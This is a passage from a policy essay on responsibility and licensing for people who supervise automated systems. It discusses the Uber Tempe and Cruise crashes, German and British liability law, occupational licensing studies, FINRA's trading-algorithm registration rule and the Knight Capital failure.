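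Finally, vehicles need a safe fallback for when no assistant responds. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage also disrupted mobile networks, and adding assistants doesn't help a car that can't reach them. The usual fallback is to stop, but a car that stops in a junction may block a fire engine. Before a company expands its fleet, a regulator could make it disconnect a group of cars from its assistants in a controlled test and count how many get out of the traffic lane by themselves. The company would need enough people nearby to move the rest.

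## Who is held responsible after an accident

A company decides how many machines each supervisor watches and what the machines do when nobody responds. But after an accident, the supervisor's mistake is often the easiest to see. A camera may have recorded the supervisor looking the wrong way, while the design decision that made the mistake dangerous was made months earlier and is known only to engineers. The best-documented example is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, though that case only partly applies to remote work because the person supervising the car sat in its driver's seat.

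### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings, and the system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. With each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was going. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

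Even then, the system did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second pause to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the safety driver time to take over. When the pause ended, braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. About 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gently.

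The Volvo's own emergency braking was off. Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. (The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result.)

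While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

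Uber put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut this to one so that it could run more cars. It banned drivers from using phones and pointed a camera at them, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times and had recently received a performance award.

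The NTSB found that the probable cause of the 2018 Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails, as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of automated vehicle testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. These findings do not settle who is legally liable, and federal law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

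### One prosecution

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019). The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision on charges to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, though she may have doubted that she could tie Uber's design and staffing decisions to a particular offence.

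Once Polk had cleared Uber, the conflict of interest was gone and the case went back to the local prosecutors. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, two and a half years after the crash. The charge required a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would have taken. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued that the prosecutors had compared her with the driver of an ordinary car when they should have compared her with another person monitoring an automated one.

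Someone who looks away from the road for five seconds in an ordinary car is likely to leave the lane, and quickly learns not to do it. In an automated car, the same person can look away dozens of times without consequence. This difference would not necessarily have cleared Vasquez of responsibility, because Uber had trained its monitors to watch for people crossing the road and had told them to keep off their phones.

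Her lawyers also said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone beside her. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. Watching television would have meant breaking a rule for her own entertainment, whereas reading work messages may have been a task that Uber once gave to a second employee. A judge refused to send the case back to the grand jury, according to ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash* (2022). No trial jury ever decided which phone she had been looking at.

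In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, after which the court could reduce the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour. Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a serious risk, so the plea meant prosecutors did not have to prove that an attentive person would have saved Herzberg. Vasquez's lawyers disputed that claim, calculating that Vasquez would have had only 1.8 seconds to notice Herzberg and react, after allowing for the time the car needed to stop.

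### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

In the second case, the authorities punished a company, mostly for how it reported the accident. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* says that the taxi did not detect her underneath it. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

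Cruise employees described the crash to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, on a video call the next morning but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems stopped that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the report had to cover events after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report then or in its follow-up ten days after the crash.

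| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
| --- | --- |
| State of California | Withdrew its permit; Cruise temporarily halted all operations |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million and a corrective action plan |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and three years of supervision under a deferred prosecution agreement |

The figures for the first three come from Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) and CarPro. The payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors, so losing the permit was probably the heaviest penalty. Under the agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted the offence and promised a safety compliance programme. The government can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. The employees Cruise identified as responsible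 had left the company, and the prosecutors' announcement mentions no charges against them.

The criminal charge concerned a false record, not the decision to let a car move after a collision without establishing where the injured person was. A false report is much easier to prove than bad software design because prosecutors can compare the report with the video. To prove the software was inadequate, they would need experts to show that it fell below a standard that hardly existed in 2023. Prosecuting the false report is still worthwhile, since regulators depend on companies for almost everything they know about this kind of accident. But a company that designed its software badly and reported the result honestly would not have faced this charge.

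### Remote supervisors so far

As of December 2026, no court, prosecutor or licensing body is widely known to have held the remote driver or remote assistant of a driverless car personally responsible for an accident. There may have been private settlements or dismissals, which companies seldom announce. People who fly drones by hand have been held responsible. In 2025, a man pleaded guilty to a federal offence after his drone, which he could no longer see, hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles.

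Three things currently help protect remote assistants from being sued or prosecuted. An injured person will usually prefer to sue the company. Driving offences are mostly written for drivers, and Waymo says its assistants are not drivers. Outsiders rarely know which assistant answered a particular request. None of this gives assistants legal immunity, and a prosecutor might well bring a case if a recording showed an assistant watching television during a fatal crash.

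### How Germany allocates liability in advance

Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a driverless vehicle strictly liable for harm that the vehicle's operation causes. The main exception is force majeure. The liability of people who work for the keeper depends on their role.

| Who | Type of liability | What has to be proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeper | Strict | The injured person proves that the vehicle's operation caused the harm |
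| Remote driver | Presumed fault | The driver is liable unless the driver proves that he or she was not at fault |
| Technical supervisor | Ordinary fault | The injured person proves that the supervisor was careless and that this caused the harm |

A remote driver is the vehicle's legal driver and so faces the same presumption of fault as any motorist. The technical supervisor is not a driver and is liable only under the general rules of the civil code. If a driverless shuttle hits a cyclist after its supervisor approves a manoeuvre, the cyclist can claim from the keeper without knowing who the supervisor was or what appeared on the screen. The cyclist would need that evidence to win a claim against the supervisor personally.

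Few people would bother to sue the supervisor, because the keeper must have liability insurance, which for an autonomous vehicle must also cover the technical supervisor. An injured cyclist can claim directly from the insurer. When the vehicle is driving itself, the law caps the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries in one accident at €10 million, twice the usual figure. The cap does not apply to claims based on proven fault, so a supervisor's carelessness could still matter after a very serious crash.

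This arrangement is sensible for compensation, but it does not settle who faces criminal charges. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so a company can receive a large administrative fine but cannot be convicted of negligent homicide. After a crash like the one in Tempe, German prosecutors would have to look for a guilty person. That might be the supervisor or a manager, but evidence against the supervisor would probably be easier to find.

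### Britain's immunity and its penalties for companies

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, does not commit a criminal offence because of the way an authorised vehicle drives itself. For example, they are not guilty if the car runs a red light. They are still responsible for matters such as insurance and must stay fit to drive. They lose the immunity if the car issues a request to take over and they fail to do so within the time allowed.

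The immunity covers only people inside vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves, so it would not have helped Vasquez, whose vehicle was a prototype. Remote assistants will usually not need it, because an assistant who only gives information is not driving. But the Law Commission would class a worker who makes a car brake in its lane as a driver, and that worker would have no special protection.

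The Act instead places responsibility on the company that answers for how the vehicle drives and, if nobody in the vehicle can take over, on the licensed operator as well. Regulators could impose fines and licence penalties. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold safety information or to give safety information that is false or misleading. If the information concerned a danger that later leads to a death or serious injury, a more serious offence applies, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. A company cannot go to prison, so each one must nominate a manager who can be personally liable for the offence. Other senior managers can also be liable if they agreed to the deception.

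A British operator that omitted from its report that its car had dragged someone, as Cruise did, could face prosecution along with its nominated manager. If its cars kept making a dangerous manoeuvre because of the omission, and one then dragged someone else, the more serious offence might apply. This puts personal liability on a manager who, unlike a remote assistant, can correct a report or withdraw a fleet. The weakness, as in the Cruise case, is that the offence punishes dishonesty about safety. A company that openly gives each assistant too many cars would have to be dealt with through its licence, and no operator yet holds one.

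### Whether blame falls on the nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the operators had acted reasonably on false information.

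In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the stall was at its worst and resumed whenever a pilot began to correct it.

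Elish also describes an exception involving the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer's responsibility. She suggests this was partly because the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiry, whereas a moral crumple zone usually forms in the days after a dramatic event.

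Much of what happened in Tempe fits her account. Within about a week of the crash, the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver could face charges. Polk had cleared the company by the time the final NTSB report set out Uber's failures in full, 20 months after the crash.

But Vasquez had more control than the other operators Elish discusses. She had a clear view, a working brake pedal and two to four seconds to use it. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her situation to respond instantly. That would be unreasonable, but she had longer than an instant, and she was not watching the road for most of that time. Elish wrote before the final report and the plea, and says that her subject is public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

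The more convincing complaint about Tempe is that Uber escaped prosecution without an explanation. Holding Vasquez responsible for looking away did not require excusing Uber, which had removed her colleague and disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Elish's argument fits Vasquez less well than it fits many remote supervisors, including the Wing pilots who are legally in command of up to 100 drones at once.

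### Whether the threat of punishment keeps people attentive

The usual reply to Elish is that people concentrate harder when they will be held personally responsible for a mistake. If supervisors could always blame the system, some would presumably watch television on duty. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The county's chief prosecutor took this view of the case when the grand jury indicted Vasquez, calling distracted driving "an issue of great importance in our community" (Voice Media Group, *Uber Backup Driver Indicted in 2018 Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman*).

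Punishment can plausibly deter a decision, such as starting a video before a shift, but it is much less likely to prevent a lapse in attention after forty uneventful minutes, because lapses are involuntary. The NTSB concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer.

Uber's experience also suggests that the threat of punishment does little if people don't expect to be caught. Its safety drivers could lose their jobs for using a phone, and at least 18 used one anyway. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that sends an immediate alert to the car and a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. These measures act before an accident and address lapses of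 attention as well as deliberate choices, so they are probably more useful than a heavier sentence.

Personal liability also has drawbacks. A remote assistant who fears prosecution may refuse to approve anything doubtful. That caution would be welcome beside a school bus, but it could delay an ambulance waiting behind the car. Assistants may also stop reporting near misses, and the company would then learn that a screen is confusing only after someone is hurt.

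### When personal blame is fair

A supervisor should be personally to blame only if four conditions hold. The supervisor must have known, or had good reason to know, that something was wrong or that their conduct was dangerous. They must have had enough time to act. They must have had the authority to act, in practice as well as in the manual. Their tools must have worked, including the display that showed the problem and the control that could have stopped it.

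The table applies these conditions to Vasquez, to the operators at Three Mile Island, and to the hypothetical supervisor who failed to close a route after one of her forty drones hit a crane.

| Condition | Tempe safety driver | Three Mile Island operators | Supervisor of forty drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Knew the phone rule and that the car could fail; her lawyers say she did not know the Volvo's braking was off | Misled about the water level | An alert appeared, but she was dealing with another |
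| Time | Two to four seconds | Hours | Three minutes, shared with the other alert |
| Authority | Full | Insufficient, according to Elish | Full, under the manual |
| Working tools | Steering and brakes worked; the alert came too late | No direct gauge | Depends on how fast the drone could change course |

Vasquez meets the conditions for being held responsible for choosing to look at a phone, whichever phone it was, unless her employer expected her to read messages while the car was moving. The operators at Three Mile Island do not meet them. The drone supervisor is a borderline case that depends on whether the second alert kept her busy for three minutes.

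Authority is the condition that companies could most easily meet on paper alone. A manual may allow an assistant to stop any car, but the assistant has much less real authority if managers question everyone who does so. A court should therefore look at how often assistants use this power and what happens to them afterwards. The company holds those records, so it should have to produce them before it can blame an employee.

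Even when all four conditions hold, the response should depend on what the person did. Someone who knowingly ignores an alert deserves a harsher penalty than someone who misreads it. Retraining is usually enough for an honest misreading. Accident investigators sometimes ask whether another person with the same training would probably have made the same mistake in the same position. If so, replacing the supervisor will not prevent the next accident. Companies that insert simulated problems into ordinary shifts could measure how often supervisors make a given mistake. If a third of a company's supervisors miss a particular kind of alert, it would be hard to justify prosecuting one of them for missing it, even if someone died as a result.

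## Whether licensing people makes a service safer

Lawmakers often try to prevent harm by licensing people, as California does with remote drivers, because blaming a supervisor after an accident can't undo it. Economists have studied whether licensing improves a service, mostly in other occupations, with mixed results. Early midwife licences saved lives, but stricter licensing rules for plumbers and painters seem to have raised prices without making customers happier.

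### What a licence is supposed to do

A licence can keep out people who lack the skill and push others to train. It also gives its holder something to lose.

The usual economic argument for licensing rests on customers being unable to judge what they are buying. If they can't tell a trained midwife from an untrained one, they will pay both the same, and midwives have little financial reason to train. The CGO's *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021), a book from an American research centre, traces this theory to the economists George Akerlof and Hayne Leland. It also describes Carl Shapiro's analysis, in which licensing may help when customers can't observe training but does harm when they can, because people who would have been happy with a cheap, basic service have to pay for training they don't value.

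The better argument for licensing remote assistants is that the robotaxi company doesn't bear all the consequences of their mistakes. A pedestrian has no say in who assists the car, and a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone may cost its owner very little. The argument that customers can't judge the quality of the work applies poorly here, because the customer is the robotaxi company, which can test its assistants and check their answers.

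Licensing also restricts the supply of workers, which raises prices. Customers who can't afford a licensed worker may hire someone worse or do without. A robotaxi company short of licensed assistants could assign each one more cars, or let the cars wait longer for answers.

### Midwives and maternal deaths

The clearest evidence that licensing makes a service safer comes from American midwifery. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to require licences for midwives, who had previously been unregulated there. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared the change in maternal deaths in states that introduced licences with the change elsewhere over the same years. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%, at a time when about 650 women died for every 100,000 live births. Midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War.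 If the whole reduction was among their patients, those women's risk of death fell by about 18%.

This design can show that licensing prevented maternal deaths only if nothing else that prevented them arrived in the same states at the same time. The obvious alternative explanation is better hygiene, but that would also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth. Anderson and colleagues found no such reduction when licensing began. Maternal deaths also had not started to fall faster in these states before the laws took effect.

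The requirements were often light. In eight of the 18 states with usable data, a midwife could get a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Even these rules reduced deaths by about 5%. Requiring an exam made no measurable difference beyond that. Requiring graduation from a midwifery school may have helped more, but the estimate is too imprecise to confirm this.

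Much of the instruction covered cleanliness, what not to do and when to call a doctor. Knowing when to call a doctor has a close equivalent in remote assistance, where an assistant must recognise when a picture is too unclear to justify an answer. A short course could teach that skill, and a state could test it with recorded scenes.

Before midwife licensing there was no regulation, whereas most later research examines the effects of tightening rules that already exist. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of US Air Force recruits, which found that those from states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no better teeth than the others. Another study they cite found no evidence that requiring nurse-midwives to work under a doctor's supervision improved babies' health. The first few hours of compulsory training may therefore improve safety much more than the next few hundred.

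A modern licence can also increase supply. Kiser studied American births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20–30% when states licensed midwives who were not nurses. The licences gave women more choice, but there was little evidence that they affected the health of mothers or babies. However, serious harm in childbirth is much rarer than it was in 1900, so a similar percentage change would be harder to detect.

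### Plumbers, painters and Uber drivers

In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) used data on more than a million requests to an American website where people hire plumbers, painters and other home-service workers. They scored each state's rules for each occupation by how much education, experience and testing they required. The rules for pest controllers in Oregon, who must be 18, pay $206 and pass two exams, were close to average in strictness. The rules for plumbers in Rhode Island, who must also have five years' experience, were about one standard deviation stricter.

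A difference of that size was associated with 2.2% fewer quotes per job and 3.2% higher prices. It had no detectable association with how often customers gave five stars or used the website again. These are correlations across states, though the researchers controlled for job type and location.

Workers could upload proof of a licence, and the website displayed a badge once it had checked the document, usually a few days later. The length of the delay was more or less random, so this part of the study supports a causal conclusion. Customers were no more likely to hire a worker after the badge appeared, but they were more likely to after the worker's first review. Farronato and colleagues reached the same main conclusions in the version they published in 2024.

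Star ratings are a poor measure of safety, as the researchers acknowledge. A customer can see that a tap still leaks but may not learn for years that a roofer ignored basic precautions. Very rare accidents might not show up in the data. The study is good evidence against strict licensing where customers can judge the result, but much weaker evidence about work that can kill bystanders.

Farronato and colleagues also list earlier research in which stricter licensing did not improve quality, or made it worse, for electricians, accountants, Uber drivers and others. Of these jobs, Uber driving is the most similar to remote driving. But Uber drivers already hold ordinary driving licences, so the result applies only to licensing beyond the ordinary driving licence.

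It is hard to tell whether testing drone pilots reduces accidents. In America, certified pilots inspect power lines and film above streets, while many people without certificates fly for fun in open fields, so certified pilots could easily have more crashes per flight even if the test made them better pilots. The FAA also hears only about the more serious accidents. It would be fairer to compare similar flights before and after a country introduced a test, with the same reporting rules throughout.

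### Costs and benefits across occupations

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, made a much broader estimate, for occupations that some states license and others don't. They used national survey data to compare the same occupation across states where different shares of its workers held licences. They estimated that licensing all of an occupation's workers, rather than none, raised wages by 15% and reduced employment in the occupation by 29%.

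They estimate that licensing destroys about 12% of an occupation's surplus, meaning the total benefit that workers and customers get from the trade. Customers value the licensed service more, but the added value covers only about 80% of the rise in price. Workers bear most of the loss, because higher wages don't fully make up for the time they spend qualifying. (New rules often exempt people already in the job, which helps explain why they tend to support licensing.)

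Kleiner and Soltas treat these effects as causal because they assume that differences in licensing between states are arbitrary. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants but neighbouring Wisconsin does not. If states instead tend to license an occupation after it causes problems, the estimates could be wrong.

The 12% figure also does not apply to every occupation. Kleiner and Soltas extrapolate that licensing appears to do more good than harm in jobs that every state licenses, such as medicine. For jobs that no state licenses, they predict that a licence would not, on average, make customers value the service more. Remote assistants are close to that group, which is a reason for caution about licensing them.

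But the calculation measures benefits by what customers will pay and leaves out harm to anyone else. Kleiner and Soltas give the example of passers-by at a construction site, whose safety the builder's customer may undervalue. For driverless cars and drones, passers-by are the main reason to consider licensing. The estimate is a useful warning about the costs of licensing, but it isn't enough to decide whether remote supervisors should need a licence.

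### When states stopped asking for a second licence

Early in the pandemic, almost every American state temporarily let doctors licensed in another state treat its residents by video. Because these doctors still needed one licence, the waivers can show what a second licence from the patient's state adds, but not what would happen if doctors needed no licence.

The effect of licensing waivers on access is fairly clear. Mehrotra, Huskamp and colleagues (2022), in *Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits*, counted visits by patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. In the first half of 2021, 5% of those who used telemedicine saw a clinician in another state. Most of these visits were by people living within 15 miles of a state border, and in over 60% of them the patient had already met the clinician in person. The waivers mostly let people keep seeing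 a clinician they knew. The study did not measure quality of care.

*Expiration of State Licensure Waivers and Out-of-State Telemedicine Relationships* (Bressman, Werner and colleagues, 2023) compared three states where licensure waivers ended in mid-2021 with five where they continued. The odds that a patient saw the same out-of-state clinician again were 24% lower where the waivers had ended. There was no such difference for clinicians who held a licence in the patient's state, which suggests that licensing was responsible. Unexpectedly, in-person visits fell by more than video visits, although the waivers did not apply to patients who crossed the border to a clinic. The two groups of states may have differed in other ways, so the study shows only an association.

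*Association of licensure and relationship requirement waivers* (Koumpias, Fleming and Lin, 2024) examined three metropolitan areas that cross state borders. After the states waived their licence requirements, video's share of out-of-state mental health visits rose by 1,680%, from under 1% to about 15%. All the states in the study waived the requirement, so there was no comparison group. They did so at about the time the pandemic made people avoid clinics, so much of the increase would probably have happened without the waivers.

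Some states have since begun to permanently recognise licences from anywhere in the country, which goes further than the licensure compact. Oh and Kleiner (2025), in *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?*, found that more people in these states got care, because doctors practised across state lines rather than moving. In a later version, they report that the share of people with a personal doctor or other regular provider rose by 6 percentage points. Their comparison of states before and after the change is better evidence of cause than the pandemic figures, but they measured access, not safety.

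There is little evidence on quality. Since 2019, Florida has let out-of-state clinicians register for telemedicine free of charge if they have a licence elsewhere and no discipline in the past five years. *Few Disciplinary Issues with Out-of-State Telehealth* (Mehrotra and Archambault, 2025) reports that more than 14,000 had registered by mid-2022. They received 16 complaints, none of which led to discipline. Over the same period, telemedicine by Florida's own clinicians led to 57 complaints and two cases of discipline.

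The publisher, the Cicero Institute, favours looser rules. These counts can't show that out-of-state care was safer, because nobody recorded how many patients each group treated and Florida admitted only outsiders with a clean record. Patients also may not notice a missed diagnosis, so they may not complain about it. Still, if the second licence had been preventing a great deal of obvious harm, the complaints would probably have shown some sign of it.

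For remote supervision, these results support accepting a test that someone has passed in another state. They don't support abolishing the test.

### Entry tests, later checks and the threat of removal

A licence usually combines a requirement to meet before starting work, later checks and the possibility of losing permission. Regimes for remote supervisors often include only some of these.

| Worker | Before starting | Afterwards | Can the authorities remove the person? |
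| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American doctor | National exam, in most cases | Hospitals check a federal disciplinary register every two years | Yes |
| Drone pilot under Part 107 | Written test | Online refresher course every two years | Yes |
| Flight coordinator, as the FAA proposes | Employer's training and a government security check | Mostly left to the employer | There is no pilot certificate to suspend |
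| California remote driver | Good driving record and employer's test | Employer receives alerts about the driving record | Yes |
| California remote assistant | Driving licence and employer's test | No set interval for retraining | Only by taking away the driving licence |
| German remote driver | Good driving record and employer's training | Regular checks by the employer | Yes |

Most of the research measures the combined effect of licensing requirements, so it offers only limited evidence about each one. The midwife study suggests that basic training accounted for much of the effect of the entry requirements, since adding an exam made no measurable difference. But entry rules can also work by excluding people. Illinois's health board estimated that the state's 1877 medical licensing law forced at least 1,400 practitioners without a degree to leave within a year.

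Checks after licensing may make a service safer, but the best evidence is only suggestive. Midwife licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 9% in towns of more than 10,000 people. In rural areas the estimated reduction was under 4% and could have been due to chance. Stricter enforcement is a plausible explanation, though towns and rural areas differed in many other ways. By many accounts, officials enforced the rules more strictly in towns, and New York City could inspect a midwife's home and equipment at any time.

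None of these studies isolates the effect of the threat of removal. To do so, researchers would need to compare places with the same entry rules but different powers to suspend people, or study a regulator that suddenly began to use a power it had neglected.

### Where a licence is likely to help

Licensing worked for midwives partly because the skill was easy to teach and check. Some remote supervision skills are also easy to teach and check. For example, an examiner can show a candidate fifty recorded street scenes and count how many school-bus signals the candidate reads correctly. An entry test is much less useful for continuous monitoring, where the danger is that a competent person stops noticing things in the fifth hour of a shift. Simulated problems during ordinary work would be a better test of sustained attention.

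The case for licensing is also stronger when the people at risk can't judge the worker. A homeowner today can read a painter's reviews, but a woman in labour in 1910 could hardly assess her midwife's knowledge of infection. People near a driverless car are worse off than either because they don't choose the service.

Finally, a regulator's power to remove people does little good unless the regulator learns about their failures. Florida's 16 complaints included five about discipline in another state, and the clinicians themselves reported three of those. Remote assistants' mistakes are harder to discover because an outsider sees only what the car did. A state that licensed assistants would need companies to report serious wrong answers along with the licence number of the person who gave them.

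Remote assistance for school buses and police directions meets the first two conditions, and a reporting rule could meet the third. A short test would be the right place to start, because it would exclude few capable people and the evidence from midwives suggests that even a light requirement can help where there was none before. A long qualification would be much harder to justify.

The state could also find out whether the test worked by introducing it in stages, as happened by accident with the midwife laws. It could require the test at half of the control centres, chosen at random, and at the rest a year later. If companies reported how often assistants at each centre gave wrong answers, regulators would have better evidence about this occupation than they have about most jobs they already license.

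## People who already answer for software: finance, law, medicine and the EU AI Act

A short test for remote assistants would have a precedent in America, where some people who supervise trading algorithms have had to pass a qualifying exam since 2017. Lawyers and doctors need no special credential to use AI, but they answer for its mistakes under the licences they already hold. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require companies to put competent people in charge of certain AI systems, but those people will not need a licence.

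### An exam for people who supervise trading algorithms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). People who trade shares for a firm have long had to pass an exam and register with FINRA, but a programmer could write the software that placed the orders without knowing any of the rules. FINRA closed this gap in 2016 and explained the change to firms in Regulatory Notice 16-21.

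FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories*, the rule now in force, requires people to register as Securities Traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy for shares and some similar securities, or if they supervise that work from day to day. To register, they must pass a general exam and a trader's exam. An algorithmic trading strategy is any automated system that generates or routes orders, except one that only passes complete orders on to a market.

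Most programmers do not have to register. If a head trader describes a strategy to a lead developer, whose team of five then codes it, only the trader and the lead developer must register. A firm that buys a finished algorithm may have no designer to register, but when the SEC (2016) approved the rule, it noted that the employee who monitors or reviews the algorithm's performance must still register. A brokerage that buys its software therefore still needs a qualified supervisor.

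The exam is the same one ordinary traders take, and it covers securities rules rather than programming. FINRA hoped that developers who knew the rules would make fewer mistakes such as failing to label a short sale (a sale of shares the seller does not own). An exam for remote assistants could also be limited to the law.

Registration also creates a record that stays with workers when they change firms. When a registered person leaves, the firm must tell FINRA why, and FINRA publishes much of the person's disciplinary history on a free website. FINRA can also bar someone from the industry. The FAA's proposed flight coordinators would have no such record.

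The definition does not depend on the kind of software. An AI agent that decides to buy shares and sends the order appears to fit it, so the employee who monitors that agent would need to register. An agent that only suggests trades for a person to place falls outside the definition. The rule is narrow but probably the closest thing now in force to a licence for supervising an AI agent.

In *GenAI*, FINRA confirms that existing rules apply to AI and asks firms to consider where a human should oversee an agent. Its next annual report, published in December 2026, makes more specific suggestions. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), these include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. A firm that followed this advice would not let its agents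 do the task for which their supervisor most clearly needs to pass an exam.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the brokerage firm Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, made an error that cost it more than $460 million. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had written new code for the router that sent orders to the market, but a technician did not copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

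The new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old function. When orders carrying the signal arrived, the eighth server ran the old function, which no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes, it made four million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building in one account. Their screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the trading.

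They also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run the old function too. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The SEC's order was against the company alone.

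FINRA's registration rule would probably not have prevented this failure. FINRA explained in its Federal Register notice that staff who install an algorithm on a firm's systems generally do not have to register, and studying for a securities law exam would not have taught them to check the eighth server. Registration is better suited to preventing failures in which software works as its designer intended but breaks a rule the designer did not know about.

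European rules deal with the Knight problem more directly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) governs investment firms that use trading algorithms. It requires them to have enough skilled staff, but leaves each firm to define the skills, provide the training and evaluate the results. Its requirements for the trading systems are much more specific.

| What happened at Knight | What the European regulation requires |
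| --- | --- |
| Nobody checked the technician's work | A person chosen by senior management authorises each deployment, and the firm records who made and approved each change |
| The router repeated completed orders | After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated employee restarts it |
| The monitoring screen gave no alerts | Alerts reach staff within five seconds |
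| Staff had no instructions for disconnecting | The firm can cancel all its outstanding orders immediately, and has a policy for using this "kill functionality" |

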